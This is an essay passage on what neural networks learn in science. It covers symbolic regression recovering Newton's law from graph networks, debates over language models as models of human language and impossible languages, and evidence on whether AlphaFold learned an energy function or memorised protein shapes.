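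Symbolic regression then fitted a formula to the message function. For an inverse-square force in three dimensions, the formula for one number in the message was (0.021m₂Δx − 0.077m₂Δy)/r³, where m₂ is the mass of the particle that exerts the pull, Δx and Δy are its horizontal and vertical distances from the other particle, and r is the distance between the two. One factor of r turns Δx and Δy into a direction, and the remaining r² gives the inverse-square law. Symbolic regression recovered the right law in all eight cases in the table (four forces, each in two and three dimensions) with short messages, in six with the penalty and in none with unrestricted messages.

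A search applied directly to a six-particle simulation produced nonsense. Cranmer and colleagues explain that dividing the problem leaves far fewer candidates to search. If the right answer combines two formulas and each has a billion candidates, a direct search must cover 10¹⁸ combinations. Once a network has learned the two parts separately, the search covers only two billion candidates.

The formula above leaves out the mass of the particle being pulled. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) reports the same omission after repeating the experiment with a method that shortens the messages during training. The paper explains that the message function may have learned accelerations instead of forces. In the example, the messages to A would then be 1.5 from B and 2 from C, and the node function would no longer need to divide. Both versions give the same predictions, so the data can't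 distinguish them.

Tan and colleagues contrast their success with the failure of the orbit network that Vafa and colleagues studied, and credit the graph network's inductive bias. This is probably right, but the graph networks also had the advantage of receiving the masses and learning from accelerations, while the orbit network received only positions.

### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem whose answer nobody knew. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and the task was to use a halo and its neighbours to predict how much denser than average the matter around that halo is. The data were 215,854 halos in a simulated universe. The trained network used only one of its 100 message numbers. In the formula that the search derived from the network, each neighbour contributes an amount that grows with its mass and shrinks with its distance, and the sum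 is then adjusted for the halo's own mass. The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one that scientists had designed by hand.

The researchers then repeated the procedure without the densest 20% of halos and got a formula of the same form. The network's average error was lower than the formula's on the training halos (0.063 against 0.081) but higher on the halos left out of training (0.142 against 0.089). The formula generalised better than the network it came from, probably because the search favoured short formulas, as it did for the flask network.

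This formula looks less like a law of nature than the force laws do. It raises distance to a power of about 20, so a neighbour counts almost fully up to a certain distance and hardly at all beyond it. The hand-designed formula also had a cut-off, since it counted only the mass within a fixed radius.

### Thirty-one bodies

*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to the solar system. The data gave the positions of 31 bodies (the sun, the planets and the larger moons) every half hour from 1980 to 2013. The first 30 years were used for training and the last three for testing.

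This network was not given the masses, so it learned one number for each body along with its weights. It divided the sum of a body's messages by that number to get the body's acceleration. This calculation follows Newton's second law, which makes the number behave like a mass. The designers also built in his third law, that forces between two bodies are equal and opposite, by making each message the exact negative of the one in the other direction.

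The network predicted accelerations accurately, but small errors accumulated, and its predicted orbits drifted from the true ones after several months. The masses it learned were wrong by 9.1% on average. The search then considered more than a hundred million candidates and selected a force proportional to M₁M₂/r² along the line between the bodies, which is Newton's law. Lemos and colleagues replaced the message function with this formula and fitted the masses again. The average error in the masses fell to 1.6%, and the predicted orbits became as accurate as those from Newton's law with the correct masses.

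These data include Jupiter's moons, whose orbits reveal its mass, whereas Vafa's simulated planets had no moons. The errors were largest for bodies with little influence on others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons.

The positions that Lemos and colleagues describe as observations come from an ephemeris, a table that astronomers calculate by fitting equations of motion to observations. The data include a position for Neptune's small moon Nereid every half hour for 33 years. Nobody has observed Nereid that often, so the astronomers had already used a theory of gravity to fill the gaps. The network still had to find the law, but its data were cleaner than any that Newton had.

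### Who supplied the theory

Lemos and colleagues write that their result was "only possible through the use of inductive biases", particularly two of Newton's laws of motion and the assumption that no direction in space is special. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, the philosopher Mel Andrews (2025) argues that no scientific use of machine learning is free of theory, because theory enters when scientists formulate the problem, collect the data, design the network, train it and evaluate the results. Theory entered the solar-system study at each of these stages. The researchers chose acceleration as the thing to predict, took positions from an ephemeris, built in the two laws, rotated the solar system at random during training and preferred short formulas at the end.

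Andrews uses "theory" broadly, to mean any prior knowledge or conception of the subject. In that sense, Vafa's orbit network also involved theory, because someone chose to describe planets by their coordinates. The claim is plausible, but it can't explain why the graph network yielded Newton's law and Vafa's didn't.

Termine, Ratti and Facchini, in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, use "theory" more narrowly, to mean the laws, models, assumptions and vocabulary of the science in question. They argue that people can build and train networks without any of this, though they need it to use the results. The orbit network supports their argument, since it was a standard transformer and predicted positions almost perfectly. But the graph networks suggest that extracting a law is harder if the network is built without theory. Their designers had to know that bodies act in pairs, that the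 effects add up and roughly how long a message should be.

The designers did not supply the force law itself. The same design learned a spring force from one set of simulations and an inverse-square force from another, so the difference must have come from the data. Newton also relied on his laws of motion to work out how gravity depends on distance. In the solar-system study, the network learned the masses and how the force depends on mass and distance, and the search program expressed the force as a short formula.

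Kieval favours building knowledge of a subject into a network because it gives scientists a reason, though not a conclusive one, to trust that the network has picked up real structure. He calls this "indirect characterization", since the designers needn't know what the network's parts represent. The designers of the solar-system network went further and decided in advance that messages would stand for forces and the adjustable numbers for masses. They didn't need a probe to find these quantities, and the network can't predict an acceleration without using them. It therefore meets Davies's standard for tacit knowledge, with one mechanism for all 465 pairs of bodies, but its designers built in much of that organisation.

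### Causes that add up

These networks assume that each cause has its full effect and that the joint effect is the sum of the separate ones. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill described this assumption in *Of the Composition of Causes*. If one force pushes a body north and another pushes it east, the body ends up where it would have been if the forces had acted one after the other. Mill contrasted this with chemistry, where water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen. A chemist who knows how two substances behave separately may have to mix them to find out what they do together.

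For Mill, this is why mechanics can calculate the effects of any combination of causes, "whether real or hypothetical". A formula extracted from a message function likewise covers a solar system that never existed, provided that the force between two bodies doesn't depend on what else is nearby. The network can't learn this condition, because its message function takes only two bodies as input at a time. If a third body, C, could change the pull between A and B, no short message from B to A could be right in every case.

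Evans's language of names and predicates composes meanings in a similar way, but combining a name with a predicate isn't addition, and we can't tell from a sentence's meaning what would happen if the world were different.

Nancy Cartwright doubts that the separate forces exist. In a 1980 essay, *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, she argues that the laws of physics are not even approximately true if we take them to describe what objects actually do. For example, neither the law of gravitation nor the law for charges alone describes how two bodies with both mass and electric charge move. On her view, adding component forces is a step in our calculations and doesn't happen in nature, so the only real force on A in the example is the one of size 5. According to the philosopher Olivier Massin, most philosophers who work on the question agree that the addition is a fiction, because otherwise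 the components and their sum would all have to be real, and A would be subject to forces of 3, 4 and 5 at once.

In the particle simulations, the program calculated a contribution for each pair and added them up, so the messages matched quantities the program had computed. The solar-system data contain only accelerations, which different sets of pulls could produce. If a body of mass 2 has an acceleration of (1.5, 2), the pulls on it could be (3, 0) and (0, 4), or (1, 1) and (2, 3). Training produced one division because a single function had to work for every pair at every moment. That is some reason to think the separate pulls are real, but Cartwright could reply that a method of calculation may work everywhere without its steps being real.

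The choice of components also depends on the network's design. Cranmer and colleagues built another version that adds energies instead of forces, and for electric charges the search found the correct energy formula. Both versions describe the same motions. Cartwright's doubt is therefore about whether the formula describes the planets. The network does calculate separate messages and add them, whether or not nature works that way.

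### Simplicity and strength

David Lewis proposed an account of laws that doesn't depend on component forces. Lewis considers all the true systems of statements about the whole history of the world. A list of every event would be very informative but hopelessly long, while we would learn almost nothing from a single trivial truth. On his account, the laws are the general statements in the system that best balances simplicity and strength, or informativeness.

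Symbolic regression similarly balances simplicity against accuracy. It measures a formula's complexity by counting its variables, constants and operations, and selects the formula where a small increase in complexity reduces the error most. In one of Cranmer's searches, for a force proportional to 1/r, the formula of complexity 14 had an error of 2.48, the one of complexity 16 had an error of 0.47, and the one of complexity 18 had an error of 0.42. The search selected the formula of complexity 16, which had the form of the true law, because going to 18 reduced the error only slightly.

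The resemblance to Lewis's account is only partial. In the solar-system study, the search had to fit 500 examples of one network's messages, while Lewis's laws must belong to the best system for everything that ever happens. A formula's simplicity also depends on the language it is written in. Cranmer and colleagues gave the search the distance r as an input and counted an exponential as three times as complex as a multiplication. With other variables or complexity scores, the search might have selected a different formula. Lewis addressed the same problem by requiring a language whose basic terms pick out natural properties. Lemos and colleagues leave that choice to scientists, and think they should treat the program's formulas as candidates for further testing.

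Lewis also requires the system to be true. Newton's law is slightly wrong about Mercury's orbit, which general relativity gets right, so strictly Newton's law isn't a law on Lewis's account. The search found a very good approximation to one.

### Sums that are not laws

A formula can add up contributions from pairs without being a law. Cranmer and colleagues extracted a second formula for dark matter, this time without using the halos' masses. It has almost the same form as the first, but each neighbour's contribution grows with its speed relative to the halo. It predicts about as well as the hand-designed formula, with an error of 0.120, because heavy halos pull harder and make things near them move faster. If one neighbour moved faster and nothing else changed, the formula would predict more matter around the halo, although speeding up a neighbour doesn't create matter. The formula therefore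 works only while speed is correlated with mass.

The law of gravitation supports counterfactuals. If Jupiter were twice as far from Saturn, its pull on Saturn would be a quarter as strong, and if Jupiter vanished, the other pulls would stay the same. The solar-system network can represent a missing planet, since the planet's messages drop out of the sums. But Lemos and colleagues tested the network only on three later years with the same 31 bodies. They expect it to be accurate only for situations like those in training, whereas the formula should hold at any scale, even for galaxies. Their confidence in the formula rests partly on three centuries of other evidence for Newton's law. With a new formula, scientists would have to test the counterfactuals themselves, by moving or removing bodies in an experiment or a reliable simulation.

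The solar-system network also has some of the breadth of a theory. The same message function covers Callisto's orbit around Jupiter, Jupiter's orbit around the sun, and the planets' small pulls on one another, which Kepler's ellipses leave out. But these are all one kind of evidence, the accelerations of bodies in space. The network treats each body as a point, so it could not explain the tides. A physicist could explain them with the extracted formula by treating the Earth as many small masses and adding up the pull on each.

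## Language models as models of human language

In the solar-system study, scientists used a network to find a law and then relied on the law. Some linguists want to use language models themselves as models, or even theories, of human language. A language model could serve this purpose without having learned a theory, just as geneticists use fruit flies as a model of inheritance in other animals although no fruit fly contains a theory of genetics. The reverse is also possible. The small network that adds modulo 113 contains something like a general principle, but mathematicians don't need it as a model of arithmetic. Researchers have to compare a network with people to find out whether it is a good model of human language, while finding out whether it holds a theory requires studying the internal processes that produce its output.

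### The dispute among linguists

Chomsky holds that children are born with strong constraints on the grammars they can learn. Linguists have often supported this with a theorem that E. Mark Gold proved in 1967. Suppose a child hears only correct sentences and has to work out how many times in a row "very" can be used. The limit may be any number, or there may be no limit. If she hears up to ten in a row and concludes that there is no limit, but the limit is ten, nothing she hears later will show that she is wrong. If she always assumes the lowest limit that fits, she will never conclude that there is none. Gold proved that for some classes of languages, every learner fails in this way. Many linguists inferred that children must rule out most grammars from the start.

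Steven Piantadosi argues that language models refute this part of Chomsky's theory. Ladyman and Nefdt explain in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?* that he thinks networks with a huge number of weights can discover hidden variables and relationships for themselves. They start without a grammar and learn to write fluently. Gold's theorem doesn't rule this out, because a learner that tracks frequencies can treat the long absence of an eleventh "very" as evidence. The argument's main weakness is the amount of data the models learn from. Llama 2, a language model from 2023, was trained on two trillion tokens, far more than anyone could hear in several lifetimes.

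Marco Baroni goes further and treats networks as linguistic theories. The best reason to do so is that a trained network assigns a probability to any string of words, so it makes exact predictions about sentences that no linguist has considered. But a theory should also explain, and a low probability doesn't show what is wrong with a sentence. Ladyman and Nefdt agree with Christopher Potts, who thinks that language models contribute to linguistic theory but are not theories themselves.

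Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, report Danny Fox and Roni Katzir's objection that language models don't separate what is correct from what is likely. Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but very improbable, while "The key to the cabinets are missing" contains a common grammatical mistake. The probability a model gives a sentence depends on grammar and on everything else that makes a sentence rare. Researchers can partly avoid the problem by comparing sentences that differ only in grammar, such as Chomsky's sentence and a copy with "sleeps" in place of "sleep".

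Gabe Dupre's more fundamental objection is that a network can get better at predicting text without becoming a better model of grammar. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition study competence, the grammar inside a speaker's mind. Speech and writing are performance, which also depends on memory, attention and what the speaker wants to achieve. For example, English grammar allows "very" to be repeated a thousand times, but nobody does this. People also write "Met Poppy at the office", although on this view the grammar requires a subject. A network that predicted text perfectly would reproduce the combined effects of grammar and these other influences.

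This shows that competence is hard to recover from text, but not that recovering it is impossible. Children also learn from other people's performance. Ladyman and Nefdt add that if text revealed nothing about competence, most of computational linguistics would be irrelevant to language. Many linguists outside Chomsky's tradition reject the distinction between competence and performance.

In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue that language models "do not replace linguistic theories" but can suggest how a brain might learn and represent grammar. Philip Resnik had warned them that two systems can do the same job by different means, as dolphins find prey by echoes and sharks by electric fields. Futrell and Mahowald reply that scientists who knew only dolphins would still learn a great deal from sharks, including which parts of the dolphin's method aren't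 necessary for hunting.

### What a model can leave out

Ladyman and Nefdt approach the dispute by asking what scientists expect of models in general. A model doesn't have to represent the mechanism behind a phenomenon. Newton's model of Mercury's orbit gives the strength of the sun's pull but doesn't explain how gravity crosses empty space. A model can also have surplus structure, parts that represent nothing. Newton's model puts the sun at rest in absolute space, but physicists can use it without believing that absolute space exists. So even if Dupre is right that networks and people produce sentences by different mechanisms, a network could still be a good model of language. Its division of words into tokens might be surplus structure.

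How well a language model serves as a model of human language depends on what it is supposed to represent. Ladyman and Nefdt consider language models good models of the text they were trained on and decent models of language learning under idealised conditions. They are cautiously optimistic that language models also capture the modal structure of language, meaning what is possible or necessary in it and not just what people happen to have said. Kepler's model of the solar system captures modal structure without including any forces. In his model, Venus has to show a full set of phases, like the moon, because its orbit lies inside the Earth's. Ladyman and Nefdt place language models somewhere between Ptolemy's model and Kepler's.

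Some of the evidence concerns hierarchy, the way phrases fit inside larger phrases. In "The keys to the old cabinet are missing", the verb agrees with "keys", not the nearer noun "cabinet". In 2016 Tal Linzen and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. It was right 99% of the time overall and 82% of the time with up to four misleading nouns between the subject and the verb, so its predictions depended on more than the nearest noun.

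The proposal's weakness is that modal structure is too easy to capture. Ladyman and Nefdt write that a body of text must have modal structure, because otherwise nobody could predict the text. By that standard, a table of how often each English word follows another also captures some, since it predicts new text better than chance. They accept this because they think models can capture modal structure to different degrees. The claim is interesting only if language models capture the limits that linguists care about, and the most disputed of these is the limit on what a human language can be.

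### Languages that no child could learn

The question form of "The dog in the corner will bark" is "Will the dog in the corner bark?" The word that moves to the front, "will", is the sixth word in that sentence but the third in "The dog will bark". The rule depends on how the phrases fit together, and linguists know of no language with a rule that always moves the sixth word. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) traces the idea of an impossible language to Chomsky, who reasoned that anyone who knew the inborn principles of grammar could design languages that people couldn't acquire in the normal way. In 2023 Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that language models can't tell possible languages from impossible ones.

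Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested this by training a new copy of GPT-2 small, a network with about 120 million weights, on each of several altered versions of a collection of English text. In some versions, they shuffled the words of each sentence, either at random or in a fixed order for each sentence length. In others, they reversed all or part of each sentence. In a third group, they replaced verb endings with a separate marker, S for singular or P for plural. In the version closest to English, the marker came straight after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf". In an impossible version, it came four words later, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf S".

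The researchers measured learning by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that a network gives to the actual words. If three words in a row get probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. A network that always split its probability equally among four words, one of them the actual word, would also have a perplexity of 4.

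Unaltered or nearly unaltered English had the lowest perplexity in each group. Random shuffles had the highest, followed by fixed shuffles of whole sentences. Reversed sentences were much closer to English, and the versions with markers barely differed from one another. In a finer test of the markers alone, the network predicted them best when they came straight after the verb.

Kallini and colleagues also swapped activations between sentences with singular and plural subjects. In all three versions with markers, including two that relied on counting, the swap changed the predicted marker, and the information followed a similar route through the network. The network learned the natural version sooner, but it evidently found an orderly mechanism for the unnatural ones too. A network can apparently have something like tacit knowledge of a rule that no human language contains.

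The result for random shuffles is weak evidence about human-like learning, because random order adds uncertainty that even a perfect learner couldn't remove. A rearrangement that can be undone, such as reversing a sentence, leaves the probability of the whole sentence unchanged, so a perfect learner would have the same perplexity on the rearranged language as on English. The results for fixed shuffles, reversals and markers are therefore more informative, because any gap between English and one of these languages reflects how a particular network learns.

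Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, objects that even the markers don't test the right thing, because one language puts the marker next to the verb and the other puts it four words away. The difference could be due to distance rather than counting. A fairer comparison would put both markers away from the verb. One might come after the verb's object, as in "He clean the bookshelf S with glee", and the other after four words, as in "He clean the bookshelf with glee S". If the network learned the first rule more easily, it would share the preference that linguists attribute to people. Such languages are hard to generate automatically, because linguists disagree about how to divide some sentences into phrases.

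### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Ziv and colleagues extended the test to nine languages and six kinds of alteration. GPT-2 learned the real language more easily in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. This count ignores the size of each difference, but most of the learning curves almost coincided. GPT-2 usually learned real languages more easily than versions with neighbouring words swapped, but not more easily than versions with the whole sentence reversed. Russian and Italian were also harder for it to learn than every altered version of the other seven languages. This last result is weaker evidence, because Ziv and colleagues divided all the languages into words in the same way, which may have put those with many word forms at a disadvantage.

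The results also vary with the details of training. In Ziv's experiment, GPT-2 learned reversed English about as well as ordinary English, or slightly better. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that GPT-2's final error was 1.81 on reversed English and 0.83 on ordinary English, with only one training run for each. Ziv and colleagues argue that a measure of what humans can learn shouldn't depend so much on these details.

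Kallini and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2 is biased towards languages in which nearby words help to predict one another. *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (McInnerney, Storks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with artificial languages of six symbols. Each language interleaved two to nine separate streams of symbols, as if several people were writing their own messages and taking turns to add one letter. To predict the next symbol, the network had to look back past all the other streams. It learned every language almost perfectly but took longer when there were more streams. The bias towards nearby information therefore slowed learning but did not limit what the network could learn.

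Larger networks seem to narrow the gap further. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 with Llama and Qwen networks of up to 14 billion weights. The table shows how much higher perplexity was for each altered language than for the version closest to English.

| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama, 3 billion | Qwen, 0.5 billion | Qwen, 7 billion | Qwen, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
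| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 34% | 39% | 39% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58% | 37% | 22% | 23% | 17% |
| Marker four words late | 33% | 13% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger networks rely more on meaning and less on grammar. Their figures only partly support this, because the gap for fixed shuffles hardly changed between the Qwen networks with 0.5 billion and 7 billion weights. The Llama and Qwen networks had also learned from trillions of tokens of ordinary text before they saw the altered languages, so they could have treated a shuffled sentence as English in code. A person who knows English can learn to read it backwards, but this doesn't show that a child could acquire backwards English as a first language.

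*Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) argues that networks reveal nothing about how children acquire language if they learn impossible languages just as well as possible ones. However, Futrell and Mahowald point out that people in a 2003 experiment learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. Linguists who believe in impossible languages reply that people can solve such a task as a puzzle, and cite the involvement of different brain regions as evidence. Error scores alone can't show whether networks also learn possible and impossible languages in different ways. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) argues that strong claims on either side are premature, partly because nobody has compared networks and people on the same altered languages.

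For Ladyman and Nefdt, these experiments matter less than they may seem to. Each trains a network on an altered language, so it tests what that kind of network can learn, not what a network trained on English has learned about English. A model trained on English could capture very well which English sentences are possible, even if an untrained copy would have learned an impossible language just as easily. The evidence on agreement supports the claim about English, but the claim that language models capture the limits of human language in general has much weaker support.

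Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, accept that researchers can't draw conclusions about people from these results until they state how a feature of the network corresponds to a feature of the mind. For example, a transformer has nearly perfect memory for the text in its context, unlike people. Researchers could restrict this memory and test whether the network gets better at separating possible languages from impossible ones. They would have to supply the link between the network's memory and human memory as a hypothesis, because the weights don't contain it.

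### Representation without a user

According to Ladyman and Nefdt, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen holds that any model represents something only if someone uses it for a purpose. The one-weight flask network multiplies its input by about 0.5, and the same calculation could give the stretch of a spring under a load. The network is a model of a gas because somebody decided that its input would be a temperature and its output a pressure.

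Eamon Duede applies a similar idea to deep networks in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*. Neuroscientists and AI researchers often call a pattern of activity a representation because of what it does inside the system. Philosophers of science usually mean that one thing stands for another, as a map stands for a city. Duede argues that a network's inputs and outputs represent in the philosophers' sense, because scientists take the numbers to denote things such as a person's height. He sees no good general reason to think that the units and weights in between also represent in this sense.

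One of Duede's examples is a network that predicts how much energy a material absorbs or releases when it forms. Its first layer seemed to group chemical elements by their places in the periodic table, and the researchers concluded that the network had learned some essential chemistry. Duede replies that they assumed what they needed to show. Each layer transforms the numbers from the one before, so a later layer might represent only an earlier layer, as a photograph of a painting of an orchard represents the painting. He also argues that what a unit contributes can change whenever a weight changes, so a single unit may not have a stable meaning.

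Duede therefore thinks of deep networks as highly idealised models. Physicists once simulated the flow of liquids with particles that jump between points on a grid. The simulation can reproduce large-scale flow, but real liquids contain no grid, so it would be a mistake to infer the structure of water from it. Likewise, a network as a whole may represent its subject even if most of its parts correspond to nothing in that subject, which is an extreme case of surplus structure.

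This is a sensible starting assumption about an unexamined network, but evidence about a particular network can overturn it. A successful probe isn't enough to do that. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that a good enough device could work out from the ripples on a pond which letters somebody had thrown in. But the Othello network's internal board corresponds to positions in the game, and interventions showed that it also affects the network's predictions.

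Duede could reply that the pattern would correspond equally well to any other game with the same structure. Its connection to Othello comes from the network's training on records of Othello games. On some accounts of representation, that causal history is enough. Van Fraassen's account also requires somebody to use the network as a model of Othello. His requirement seems right for scientific models, since using a model includes deciding what it is for. But requiring a user for everything that represents would be odd, because the user's own thoughts would then need another user.

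On van Fraassen's view, a newly trained language model that nobody has studied isn't yet a scientific model of anything. But its internal causes already have whatever organisation training gave them, and changing an activation would have the same effect whether or not anyone tried it. The modular addition network was placing numbers on circles before Nanda and colleagues discovered this. Davies's account of tacit knowledge doesn't require anyone to know about the mechanism either, and a language model's input and output words already mean something to people. The model could therefore have tacit knowledge of a grammatical rule that no linguist has noticed. To use that knowledge in a theory of human language, a linguist would have to find the mechanism, state the rule and test whether people follow it too.

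## Protein networks and the argument from success

Researchers have traced a rule from input to output only in small networks, such as the one that adds modulo 113. Nobody has done this for AlphaFold, a network from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. But AlphaFold is very successful, and some philosophers think success alone is a reason to believe that a network has captured something real.

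### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 kinds, that folds into a compact shape. The shape affects what the protein does in a cell and which drugs can attach to it, but measuring the shape in a laboratory is slow and expensive. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids, often with nearly the accuracy of an experiment. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a database now offers predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins.

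AlphaFold 2 also receives the sequences of related proteins. Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 12 touches a negatively charged one at position 80. If a mutation makes position 12 negative, the two repel each other, and a second mutation that makes position 80 positive restores the attraction. When related proteins often show such paired changes, the two positions are probably in contact. One part of AlphaFold turns these patterns into information about the distance between every pair of amino acids, and another part turns the distances into a three-dimensional shape. The network can then refine its prediction by taking it as an extra input, a step called recycling. It also estimates how accurate the result is.

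None of this obviously requires a theory of folding, which would explain a protein's shape by energies and forces. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen held that a protein settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, which depends on the forces between its atoms and on the effects of heat. Differences in free energy also determine how common each shape is. At room temperature, a shape with about 1.4 kilocalories per mole less free energy than another is ten times as common. A theory that gave the free energy of every shape would therefore also predict whether a protein has a second common shape, how a mutation affects the protein, and how tightly a drug binds to it.

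Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, explain why it is hard to predict a protein's shape by finding the one with the lowest energy. Scientists have to approximate the energy well enough without making the calculation too slow, and then search for the shape that minimizes it. If each of 100 links in a chain could take only three positions, there would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ shapes to search.

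### Why success might be evidence

The no-miracles argument began as a defence of scientific realism, the view that our best theories are approximately true and that the unobserved things they describe, such as electrons, exist. The philosopher Hilary Putnam called realism the only philosophy that "doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the argument to networks:

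1. Trained networks make very accurate predictions about new cases.
2. This would be a miracle if their representations and computations did not at least roughly correspond to things and laws in the world.
3. We should prefer a straightforward explanation of their success to a miraculous one.
4. So the representations in successful networks probably correspond to real things, and the theories implicit in these networks are approximately true.

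They then apply the argument to researchers' explanations of networks. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations in every layer, and interventions confirm that the network uses them, it would be a miracle if the explanation were badly wrong. Their example is the account of modular addition by Nanda and colleagues. This second argument is stronger because it is based on evidence about each step, not only about the output.

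The second premise needs care with probabilities. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 networks match real structure, and all 10 succeed. If 5% of the others succeed by some other means, that adds about 50 successes, so a successful network has only a one in six chance of matching real structure. Few networks without real structure would succeed, but they would still make up most of the successes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi refer to a version of the argument by Dawid and Hartmann that avoids this mistake by considering how often theories in a field succeed. If 600 of the 1,000 networks succeeded and the 5% rate still held, at most 50 of the successes would come from networks without real structure, and the argument would be strong.

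However, we seldom know how likely a particular network is to succeed by other means. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, the philosopher Claus Beisbart thinks present networks have too narrow a range for us to infer from their success that they track laws or causes, since they may succeed just by picking up correlations. He doesn't object in principle to drawing that inference from very broad success. AlphaFold covers an enormous number of proteins, but it answers one kind of question about them. The best way to test the second premise is to find cases where a network that had learned energies and forces would give different answers from one that had memorised shapes.

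### An energy-like score

Roney and Ovchinnikov suspected that AlphaFold 2 had learned something like an energy function and needed the related sequences mainly for the search. To test this, they withheld those sequences and gave the network a protein's own sequence and a candidate shape, or decoy. They entered the decoy through an input meant for known shapes of related proteins. They removed the decoy's amino-acid sequence and most of its side chains, the parts that differ between amino acids, so that the network could not infer the answer from them.

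They scored each decoy by multiplying AlphaFold's two confidence estimates by a measure of how closely its output resembled the decoy. The test covered 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each. They compared this score with those from DeepAccNet, a network built to judge predicted shapes, and from the energy function that scientists designed by hand for the program Rosetta. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means a method put all the decoys in the right order. The last column shows how similar each method's top-ranked decoy was to the true shape, also with a maximum of 1.

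| Method | Average rank correlation | Average similarity of first choice |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| DeepAccNet | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Rosetta | 0.760 | 0.901 |

Without decoys or related sequences, AlphaFold's predictions for these proteins had an average similarity of only 0.408. It could recognise good shapes that it couldn't find, which is hard to explain if it had simply memorised the shape for each sequence. It also beat every other method on proteins from CASP14, a prediction contest held in 2020. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* reports that many of the more successful methods for picking out the best shapes in a later contest used one of AlphaFold's confidence estimates or a slightly modified version of it.

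Roney and Ovchinnikov also used the score to guide a search. One copy of AlphaFold proposed a shape, a second copy scored it, and the computer adjusted the first copy's input to raise the score. This substantially improved the predictions for 50 of 123 proteins, as we would expect if the network could score shapes well but lacked a good method of searching for them.

But "energy" has a loose meaning here. Roney and Ovchinnikov use it for any function whose best values are near the true shape and which generally reflects how likely a shape is, and they say it need not be a physical free energy. A score could have these properties without containing anything that corresponds to electric charge or the repulsion between atoms. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* reports that AlphaFold was good at predicting which proteins bind to one called LC8, and that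 its scores were correlated with the measured strength of binding. The paper takes a middle position, concluding that AlphaFold has learned an energy function, but one that probably resembles the natural one only near its lowest points.

### Proteins with two shapes

Some proteins switch between two quite different folds, often when they bind to another molecule. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested AlphaFold on 92 of these proteins. Both folds of each protein were probably in AlphaFold 2's training data. The tests covered several versions of AlphaFold 2, the newer AlphaFold 3, and two methods designed to make AlphaFold 2 produce more varied structures. Together, these made more than 280,000 predictions but predicted both folds for only 32 proteins. AlphaFold 3 by itself predicted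 both for seven.

They also tried seven proteins for which one of the shapes could not have been in the training data. About 280,000 more predictions produced the missing shape with at least moderate confidence for only one of them. Five of the seven were distant relatives of a protein that probably was in the data, and the one success was the relative with the most similar shape-switching section. Another of the seven, BCCIPα, has a sequence 80% identical to that of BCCIPβ but a completely different shape. More than half of the predictions for BCCIPα had the shape of BCCIPβ. This isn't clearly a failure, because experimenters determined the shape of BCCIPα only when it was attached to another protein, and it might have a different shape alone.

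Chakravarty and colleagues challenged the energy hypothesis most directly, by applying the same kind of ranking that Roney and Ovchinnikov had used to the two shapes of fold-switching proteins. It ranked the lower-energy shape higher 50% of the time, no better than chance. AlphaFold's confidence was also misleading. With the most successful sampling method, about 30% of all predictions matched neither known shape, compared with nearly 70% of the highest-ranked predictions.

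The researchers also tested whether AlphaFold 2 had memorised shapes. The end section of the bacterial protein RfaH forms helices in the resting protein, but experiments show that it folds into a flat sheet on its own. When the researchers gave AlphaFold 2 only the sequence of this section, with no related sequences and no recycling, all 25 predictions were helices. An accurate energy function would have favoured the sheet. We would expect helices if the network had stored the shape from the complete protein and associated it with the sequence.

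Schafer and Porter (2024), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*, tested eight fold-switching proteins on CFold, a network with AlphaFold 2's design but trained on fewer known shapes. A review, *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026), reports a test in which none of 1,200 shapes predicted by CFold agreed with experiment. The evidence doesn't show that every success depends on memory, and the title of the published version of Schafer and Porter's study limits the claim to predictions of "some" alternative shapes.

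These results are compatible with Roney and Ovchinnikov's if AlphaFold's score is rough. Most decoys are wrong, some badly, so even an imprecise score can rank them. But two shapes that a protein does take may differ very little in energy, and the difference can change when the protein binds to something, so a score that is excellent at rejecting bad shapes can still be useless for choosing between two good ones. A rough score doesn't fully explain the RfaH result, though, because AlphaFold made the same wrong prediction every time.

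### Binding sites that should not bind

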